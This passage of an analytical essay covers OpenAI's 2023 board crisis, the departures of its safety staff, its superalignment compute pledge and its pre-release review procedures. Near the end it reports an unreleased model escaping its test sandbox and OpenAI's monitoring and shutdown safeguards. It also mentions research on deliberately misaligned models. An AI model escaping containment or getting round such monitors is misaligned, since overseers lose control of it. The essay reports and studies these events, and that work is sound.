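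The offer also made the venture capitalists push harder. Some had been ready to fund a new company under Altman and Brockman. That became impossible once the two were due to join Microsoft, so the firms could save their money only by getting Altman back into OpenAI.

Nadella did not really want to carry out the plan either. He called it "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than the team joining a competitor. Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models and still owed OpenAI billions under existing agreements. By Monday it was willing to see Altman return if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance.

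The directors faced a harder choice, with three possible outcomes. The staff might stay without Altman, Altman might return under a new board, or he might take the staff to Microsoft. If the directors valued these outcomes at 100, 40 and 0 (invented numbers), giving in would guarantee them 40. Holding out would get them 100 if the staff were bluffing about leaving and 0 if not, so it would make sense only if they put the chance of a bluff above 40 percent. A director who thought Altman's return nearly worthless might have gambled on a much smaller chance.

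Some of the employees who threatened to resign were probably bluffing. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, especially once most colleagues have signed, and only a few people had left. The signatories wrote at one point that they "may choose to resign", although they ended the letter more firmly. If half of them had stayed, OpenAI might have survived as a smaller lab. But the directors could find out only by risking the whole company, and the people who knew best how to run it were among those threatening to leave.

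The board made one threat that might have worked. According to the letter, the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something to this effect when executives warned that the company would not survive without Altman. The remark appalled the staff, but it had some logic as a bargaining position, because it is hard to pressure directors who own no shares and are prepared to see the company fail. Murati seems to have believed the threat. She texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi".

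Microsoft's offer greatly weakened that threat. Destroying OpenAI could serve a safety mission if it stopped dangerous work, but it would achieve little if the same people did the same work elsewhere. The offer therefore gave even directors who cared only about the mission a reason to settle. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus" for the directors when they considered how best to serve the nonprofit's mission.

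### Silence, a reluctant successor and executives who changed sides

The directors weakened their position by refusing to explain why they had fired Altman. Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless he saw evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the board released a fuller statement saying that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but it still gave no examples.

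Other people gave their own accounts of the firing. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", The Mendocino Voice reported. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", Fortune (2023) reported. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Toner did not give her detailed examples in public until May 2024. By then, Fortune (2024) recalled, the lack of clear reasons had made Altman look like the victim of "clumsy amateurs".

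The board's chosen successor, Murati, also held the role in name only. The board gave her less than a day to prepare, and according to Toner she did not want the job unless the directors could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati herself could do that, since she knew the complaints first-hand and the staff trusted her. In Toner's telling, Murati waited to find out "which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". Toner added that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had helped cause the firing.

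Murati's complaints were real and long-standing. In a September 2022 document, which she apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that "constant panic" around projects and goals created chaos. But at the trial she described her concerns as "completely management related". By her own account, she had wanted Altman to stay and feared that OpenAI would fall apart. On that account, she wanted him to manage better, and the directors mistook her complaints for support for firing him. Toner's testimony suggests a less flattering explanation, that Murati waited to see who would win. Both could be true, and the texts from that weekend do not settle the question.

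The mistake hurt the board either way. Once Murati and Sutskever signed the letter, employees could see that the board's main inside witnesses were calling for Altman's return.

### Whether a better-prepared board would have won

A better-prepared board might well have won. The directors' opponents were not united on Friday night. Microsoft had declared its commitment to Murati, and the executives who later issued the ultimatum gave the board the option of explaining its decision. In their letter, employees complained about the process, including Murati's replacement within two days. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. Some staff might have hesitated to sign, and Microsoft might have decided it was safer to support the new chief executive, if the directors had first secured a successor who would defend the decision in public, given Nadella proper notice,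 told employees that the share sale would go ahead, and published a few documented examples.

But preparing would have required the directors to tell more people, and Sutskever believed that Altman would find a way to stop the process if he learned of it. Even if each of ten executives had only a one-in-twenty chance of tipping Altman off, the chance that at least one did would have been 40 percent. Altman could then have rallied the staff and investors before the vote, or tried to change the board's membership. Publishing examples was also risky, because Sutskever had not checked much of what Murati told him. Altman could have denied the accusations, and Murati could have declined to stand behind them.

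The directors also could not have promised employees the money from selling their shares, because Thrive would decide whether to buy them, and it was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return. Microsoft wanted to keep its access to leading AI technology, whatever it thought of Altman's honesty.

Preparation would probably have improved the board's chances a good deal, but only if someone senior inside OpenAI had been willing to lead the company and defend the dismissal. The directors needed that person before 16 November, and Murati's later testimony suggests that it could not have been her. Their chances would have been even worse if they had fired Altman to delay products, because a credible new chief executive could not then have reassured Microsoft and the investors by promising to keep releasing those products on schedule.

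### What changed afterwards

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. Asked at the trial why he had suggested no safety specialists for the board, Nadella said he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He had been looking for people mature enough to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up". One of the people he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, joined the board in March 2024.

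In May 2024 the board set up the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of its original members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. OpenAI also announced that it had recently begun training its next flagship model, before the committee's first review. Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a release. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's, whose directors are otherwise the same.

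The committee's power to hold back a model is arguably more usable than the power OpenAI's board tried to use in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman. Holding back a single model does not give staff a reason to leave together or investors a reason to think they have lost their money. But the committee's members sit on a board that took its present form because the previous one lost, and they know what happened to directors who provoked the staff and Microsoft at the same time.

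The firing probably did delay one product, the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT. At its developer conference on 6 November 2023, OpenAI had promised to open the store later that month. In early December it told developers that unexpected things had kept it busy and that the store would open in the new year. The store opened on 10 January 2024, about six weeks late. OpenAI did not mention safety, and the most likely cause is that the crisis had taken up everyone's time. The store offered variations on a model that customers could already use, so the delay did not hold back a new model.

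## Resignations from OpenAI's safety teams and what they changed

By the end of November 2023, three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had left OpenAI's board. Employees who thought the company was moving too fast could no longer expect the board to act for them, though they could still complain to their managers or resign. Over the following year, many of the company's safety specialists resigned, mostly one at a time and without a common demand, unlike the employees who had won Altman's return.

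### The superalignment team and its computing pledge

OpenAI announced its superalignment team on 5 July 2023, co-led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Their standard technique at the time depended on people judging a model's answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that this technique would stop working once models became much smarter than the people judging them.

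The team gave itself four years to find a solution. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment as a human expert, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems. To check whether the method worked, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests detected them.

The work needed a lot of computing power. OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to it over four years. Leike tweeted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

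Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that the company never told the team how it would count the 20 percent. One of his sources listed three possible interpretations, which differ greatly in the early years. The table gives each year's share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
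| The full share every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The share spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Most of it at the end | 1–2% | 1–2% | 1–2% | 14–17% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until July 2026 and still kept its pledge. The pledged amount would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company bought more chips. If that total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

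The team received very little computing power under any interpretation but the last. About six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent. It had a share of the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. It could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

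According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the Superalignment team's share of OpenAI's computing power was about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. That would be consistent with saving most of the team's computing power for the fourth year of the project, but OpenAI dissolved the team before the first year was over.

In August 2024 Altman defended OpenAI by writing that it had committed at least 20 percent of its computing power to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV (2024) reported. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had pledged the computing power to aligning superintelligence, and had described its safety work on products such as ChatGPT as separate. Counting work on existing products towards the 20 percent would make the pledge much easier to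 keep.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's chip shortage grew worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, and he had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source objected that the team had been short of chips from the start. Both accounts could be true, since a team already losing most of its arguments would lose more without its best advocate. If so, the researchers working on loss of control ended up worse off than if the board had never tried to dismiss Altman.

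### The departures of 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned". Two other safety-minded researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, had already left that year. Fortune (2024) also listed Leopold Aschenbrenner, but OpenAI had reportedly fired him for leaking information, so he shouldn't be counted among those who left in protest.

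Explaining his resignation on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever, by contrast, said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

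Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team. The company reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities, but he had also left by late August.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports the best-known estimate of the wider losses, which came from Kokotajlo. He estimated that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, about 16 remained, meaning that nearly half had left within several months. He thought the resignations were "just people sort of individually giving up." The figure is one person's estimate, and he had himself left the company in April. He could not speak to everyone's reasons, and some of those who left may have found better jobs.

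In October 2024, OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, which had advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after six years at OpenAI and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams, as Brundage explained in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. Some projects went to a new mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI later disbanded that team too and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

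Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team, described the team's end to the jury in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She testified that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that work.

According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to disband the superalignment team as well. But Bloomberg had reported that team's dissolution in May, and Kahn reported four days later that OpenAI had told the staff. The 2024 reports are more reliable on this point than a recollection, or a journalist's summary of one, from some 18 months later.

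Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, made his departure public in January 2025 and warned that AI labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity's future. The same week, investors were panicking over a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Whether the resignations slowed OpenAI

Resignations can slow a company if it needs the leavers' skills, if their complaints embarrass it, or if they prompt regulators to step in.

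OpenAI mostly lost skills it could do without in the short run. The superalignment researchers studied how to control future systems, and the company could train and sell its next model without them. Their loss may have had some effect on products. Goldman points out that researchers worried about AGI also developed some of the best methods for stopping today's models from writing malware or helping people make biological weapons. Schulman had worked on a chat interface at OpenAI before ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI was hiring fast, growing from about 770 employees at the time of the board crisis to roughly 1,700 by October 2024.

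Anthropic's choice of research also suggests that OpenAI did not slow down much. Late in 2024, after half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He did so because OpenAI had succeeded with them first, according to a Reuters investigation that Inside Retail carried in June 2026. If OpenAI had lost skills it badly needed, it would probably not have been shaping its competitors' research priorities.

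OpenAI gave its remaining safety testers less time, so the loss of staff did not make testing a bottleneck that delayed releases. By April 2025 it allowed days for safety testing that had once taken months, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The resignations may not have caused this. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before Sutskever announced his departure, so testing was already rushed while he and Leike still worked there.

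Leike's criticism embarrassed OpenAI. Altman and Brockman answered him publicly, and on 28 May, eleven days after his posts, the board announced its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) did not mention the resignations in the announcement, though PBS and other outlets reported the two stories together. The timing suggests that the criticism at least sped up the committee's creation, though the board may already have been planning it.

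Even if OpenAI formed the committee out of embarrassment, the committee caused very little delay. It had 90 days to recommend changes to OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI was already training its next flagship model. Schulman, whom the board had put on the committee as head of alignment science, left before the 90 days were over.

Most of the departures were much less embarrassing for OpenAI than Leike's. Sutskever had praised the company, and Brundage called it "an exciting place" for many kinds of work. Others said little, in some cases because their exit contracts threatened their shares if they criticised the company. Public embarrassment is a weak form of leverage when critics could lose so much money by speaking out. Kokotajlo refused to sign such a contract and expected to lose shares worth at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder.

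The effect on politicians is easier to trace because they gave their sources. On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators sent Altman a letter with twelve questions, the first of which was whether OpenAI still planned to honour the 20 percent pledge (U.S. Senate, 2024). In footnotes, they cited a Vox article about the resignations and Kahn's report on the missing computing power. Warren and Trahan, two other members of Congress, also wrote to Altman, arguing that OpenAI appeared to be putting commercial success ahead of safety.

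OpenAI replied to the senators within ten days. It repeated the company-wide version of the pledge, and Altman said the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model. Government testing might delay a release, but the senators had asked only for access, not for OpenAI to hold back any release, and their letter had no legal force of its own.

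In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, wrote in support of SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety rules for the most powerful models. They said that OpenAI's objections to it "do not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed the bill the following month. When City AM described the shorter tests in April 2025, no binding rules in the United States or Britain required longer ones.

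### How resignations change the staff who remain

Resignations also affect the balance of opinion inside a company. If 30 of a company's 100 employees are cautious about its technology and half of those 30 resign, 15 of the remaining 85 are cautious. The cautious share has fallen from 30 percent to about 18 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. More generally, if a share p of the staff is cautious and a fraction f of the cautious staff leaves, the new share is p(1 − f)/(1 − pf).

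This selection effect matters most in small groups. If a manager at this company picks five people at random to discuss a launch, the chance that none of them is cautious rises from about 16 percent to about 37 percent. The effect may be greater, because the people most willing to resign over a principle may also have been the most willing to raise it in a meeting.

Replacing the 15 people who left may not restore the balance. If 30 percent of the new recruits are cautious, the overall share of cautious staff recovers only to about 20 percent, or less if the resignations have discouraged cautious people from applying.

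Hiring appears to have weakened the position of OpenAI's AGI safety specialists about as much as resignations did. Thirty specialists would have made up about 4 percent of the company's 770 employees in November 2023. If all 30 had stayed while the company grew to 1,700, they would have made up slightly under 2 percent. The 16 who did stay made up about 1 percent. These figures are rough because they leave out new safety hires and cautious people in other jobs.

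Kokotajlo similarly told Goldman that majority opinion and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a company. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was suitable to publish. He had been gone for four months by then, so some of this must have been second-hand.

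A resignation can outweigh the selection effect if it persuades enough of the people who stay. Leike tried to do this, ending his posts with an appeal to OpenAI's employees to change its culture from within. If his departure had made six of the remaining 70 incautious people in the example more cautious, the cautious share would have recovered to about 25 percent. There is little sign that this happened at OpenAI, though outsiders would have trouble seeing it.

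### Leavers who found or join rivals

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab usually keeps working in AI and may strengthen another lab. In the most important case, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy, left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. They said they were worried about safety. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, the founders had also quarrelled with colleagues over power and credit.

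Dario Amodei pressed for safety commitments inside OpenAI before he resigned. According to Tech Brew's summary of his private notes, his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019 was that OpenAI keep its Charter's promise to help a safer rival that was closer to AGI. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft's veto over mergers could block such help. He left the following year.

Anthropic then trained its first chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and kept it from the public, as a supporter of slower deployment would have wanted. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei later called this "very commercially expensive" and said he had feared starting an arms race in which companies released powerful models without adequate safeguards.

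The race began anyway, partly because of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Altman heard rumours of it in mid-November 2022 and ordered staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Compared with that plan, a rival founded by OpenAI's own dissenters brought the launch forward by three to four months.

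That estimate depends on anonymous sources and on a plan that OpenAI might have changed for other reasons. Another competitor could have provoked the same rush a few weeks later. But it is rare to know even roughly when a release would otherwise have happened, and here the resignations appear to have sped up deployment before Anthropic had released anything. Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT, and the two companies have competed closely since.

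Leike's move to Anthropic may have increased the total amount of alignment research, even as it helped a competitor's recruiting and reputation. His team at OpenAI had been short of chips, and Anthropic's founders had promised to put safety first. If the New Yorker's figure is right, Anthropic would not have had to give him much computing power to exceed what OpenAI had provided. Discoveries about controlling AI can also spread between companies, and OpenAI had itself planned to share the superalignment team's results widely.

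Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which The Verge Today (2024) describes as a start-up focused on developing AGI safely. It might show that advanced AI can be built more carefully, or it might become one more company trying to build it first. Its competitors have no launch to respond to while it has nothing on sale, but the ChatGPT episode shows that a rumour of a launch may be enough to make them respond.

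Some think the people who left OpenAI spread safety work, while others think they added competitors to the AI race. Both could be right, because the first claim is about the quality of safety research and the second is about speed. On speed, the second group has the better evidence. Its case would be weaker if OpenAI would have advanced just as quickly with the Amodeis' help had they stayed, which is quite possible because Dario Amodei was responsible for some of the core technology behind ChatGPT. But OpenAI would then have had one fewer competitor to rush against in November 2022.

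### Whether staying would have achieved more

Several of the employees who resigned said they had already tried to use their influence at OpenAI and had got as far as they could. That was their answer to the criticism that by leaving they gave up whatever influence they had.

Leike said that trying to do safety research at OpenAI had been like "sailing against the wind". He had the strongest case for leaving, because a research team that cannot get chips can do little research, however long its members stay. Kokotajlo had joined in 2022 hoping that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer, and gradually lost confidence that it would. He had begun to think about leaving before the board crisis, and the removal of the safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". He regretted not resigning sooner.

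Brundage gave milder reasons for leaving. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do, so he did not expect to add much by repeating it. He could publish more freely from outside, and people would have less reason to suspect him of protecting his employer. He accepted that some limits on publication were reasonable for a company, but OpenAI's had become too tight for him.

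These accounts come from people explaining their own decisions, and people who found it worthwhile to stay have had less reason to write about it. Some former superalignment researchers stayed. Kokotajlo said that friends of his had moved to other teams, where OpenAI let them work on similar projects. Brundage's teams had started OpenAI's programme of outside testing and produced its first system cards, which describe a model's risks when it is released. He had to be an employee to make these changes to how the company deployed its models.

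The safety staff who resigned might have had more influence if they had first threatened to leave unless their demands were met. Such a threat gives managers a reason to make concessions, but that reason disappears once the person has left. Employees who wanted Altman back used this tactic very effectively in November 2023. It would have been harder for the safety staff, because 30 people whose work was not needed for the next product could not have threatened to shut the company down. They might still have won a smaller concession, such as the computing power they had been promised, particularly if Sutskever and Leike had publicly set a deadline for it.

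None of those who resigned is known to have tried this. Their advice to others was less pessimistic than their reasons for leaving. Kokotajlo thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, and Brundage still recommended working there to most people, especially on safety and security.

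## Safety reviews before a release, and when they have held a model back

Reviewers who object to a model's release can delay it by withholding approval, without having to resign or win over the public. They cannot delay it if someone senior overrules them or nobody consults them.

### Who reviews a model and who can overrule them

OpenAI's best-known early review body was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which it shared with Microsoft. Microsoft described the board in a submission to the British government, which AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* and dates to 26 October 2023. The two companies set up the process in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release. Staff then wrote up the model's capabilities, its risks and what they had done about them, with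 results from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran its own later review of each product it built from a model.

Sharing the board with Microsoft had an advantage for anyone who wanted to object, since Altman could not give orders to Microsoft's staff. But Microsoft was not neutral, because it wanted OpenAI's models for its own products, including the chatbot in its search engine, Bing.

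After the November 2023 crisis, OpenAI published its own review procedure. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reports that executives would decide on releases and the board could reverse their decisions. A new Safety Advisory Group would examine the test results. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms, so the person most likely to want a launch chose the people who might advise against it.

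OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the second version of this procedure, which works in five steps:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs slower testing by human experts.
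3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards they plan to use.
4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The procedure has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Both thresholds concern harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a reviewer who thinks a model is only unreliable or unpleasant cannot cite either one.

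Under these rules the advisory group can only recommend, and OpenAI expects it to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Other employees can report suspected breaches and, with some exceptions for sensitive information, ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Leaders who override the group would therefore have some trouble keeping that secret from their staff.

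The Safety and Security Committee has more power because it can delay a release. OpenAI reported that the committee used its new role to review the safety assessment of o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024. The heise online article *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned the committee's independence because all its members also sat on OpenAI's board.

Other AI labs, like OpenAI, have written safety rules. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features they share include conditions for halting development and schedules for testing. It is harder to find out what happens when the rules conflict with a launch.

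### The disputes over GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

The first known dispute about the DSB dates from the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This does not establish that OpenAI released the other two anyway, and the DSB may not have finished reviewing them.

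Microsoft, one of the two companies that ran the DSB, had also tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about this either. The evidence is better in this case because Microsoft eventually admitted it. Kevin Roose (2024) reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* that a Microsoft spokesman first denied the story, then confirmed that small tests of Bing had included results from an early version of GPT-4. The DSB approved these tests later but had not reviewed them beforehand, so Microsoft bypassed the reviewers rather than overruling them.

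The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is harder to settle. OpenAI announced this faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman. In her testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Mira Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She also testified that she had the model reviewed anyway. The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever's memo described the same disagreement about that model.

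Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended instead that the model had no safety review at all, The Mendocino Voice reported.

The two versions agree that Altman wrongly said the model could skip the review, but they conflict on whether it did. Murati's version is better supported, because she ran OpenAI's products at the time and was speaking under oath, whereas Molo was describing facts he still hoped to prove. Sutskever did not know whether the model had skipped the review. Murati had some reason to favour her version, since an unreviewed launch would have reflected badly on her too. Altman rejected such testimony, and the verdict did not settle the point. A dated record of the DSB's decision would be much better evidence than anyone's memory.

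If Murati is right, someone tried to avoid the review, but it went ahead because a senior executive insisted. That would be a success for the procedure, though the review apparently had little effect on the schedule, since OpenAI still announced GPT-4 Turbo at its developer conference.

### Reviewers who faced a launch date

Google's Bard is the best-documented case of a company launching a model after its reviewers recommended against it. Nico Grant and Karen Weise (2023) reported in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* that two employees who reviewed AI products for Google recommended blocking Bard's release in March 2023, when the company was hurrying to answer ChatGPT. The reviewers thought the chatbot produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Two people familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, who led the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation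 from their report and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

Gennai gave a different account. She said the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to launch Bard because it was an experiment. She also said she had corrected some inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the report. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. If so, the objections may have affected how widely Google released Bard at first, even though they did not stop the launch.

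Gennai's defence also points to a weakness in the procedure. If reviewers can list risks but cannot recommend against a launch, the company gets their expertise without giving them any control over the launch date. People who read the final report may not learn that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the first big test of the procedure it had adopted the previous December. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that safety staff felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had already set. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the reporters, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the team that ran the tests said they were done in a single week, which was enough time to complete them but not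 the best way to do it.

OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It announced GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

Fortune also reported that the testers worked 20-hour days before the same launch, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. When OpenAI published its scores that August, however, it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, and its rules at the time allowed the release of models rated medium. An extra month of testing might therefore have led to the same decision. The problem with the one-week test is that OpenAI launched the model before anyone could have known this.

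### How long the tests took

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Cristina Criddle, Financial Times, 2025) reported that testers were given days for testing, down from months. The table lists her figures alongside the reports on GPT-4o.

| Model | Release | Reported test period | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | It spent more than six months making the model safer after training |
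| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week, or nine days in Fortune's account | It did not cut corners |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Automated tests have made the process more efficient |

The real fall in testing is probably smaller than the fall from six months to one week, although it is still large. GPT-4's six months included time spent fixing the model as well as testing it, and the figure for o3 covers only some of the testers. OpenAI also had much less experience with GPT-4, which was a bigger leap from its predecessor than many later models were.

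Short tests can miss faults that take a long time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If a hidden fault takes 60 days to find on average, and the chance of finding it is the same each day it stays hidden, the chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/60). That is about 14 percent after nine days and 95 percent after six months.

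Automation could make up the difference, but tests would have to run 20 times as fast to fit six months of work into nine days. That may be realistic for a fixed list of questions that a computer can ask and grade by itself. It is less realistic for faults that testers find only by trying something nobody had thought of.

Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Criddle that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Former staff also complained that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. The company replied that the versions were "basically identical". Four days after Criddle's report, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, where it said that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. Critics wanted it to fit the pace of its releases to its testing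 instead.

### OpenAI's stricter requirements in 2026

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it during tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the pause covered the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

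OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach that threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level.

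The company then added checks at several stages of a model's development. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI called its guidelines early and described full safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

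Unlike a check just before public release, the one before wider internal use can also delay a model's use by OpenAI's own engineers.

OpenAI described the whole system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* and acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Some of its safeguards do not depend on when a model is released. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if its monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

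OpenAI also faces some outside pressure to follow its own rules. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Executives who overruled their reviewers in breach of that document might have to answer to a regulator as well as to their staff.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

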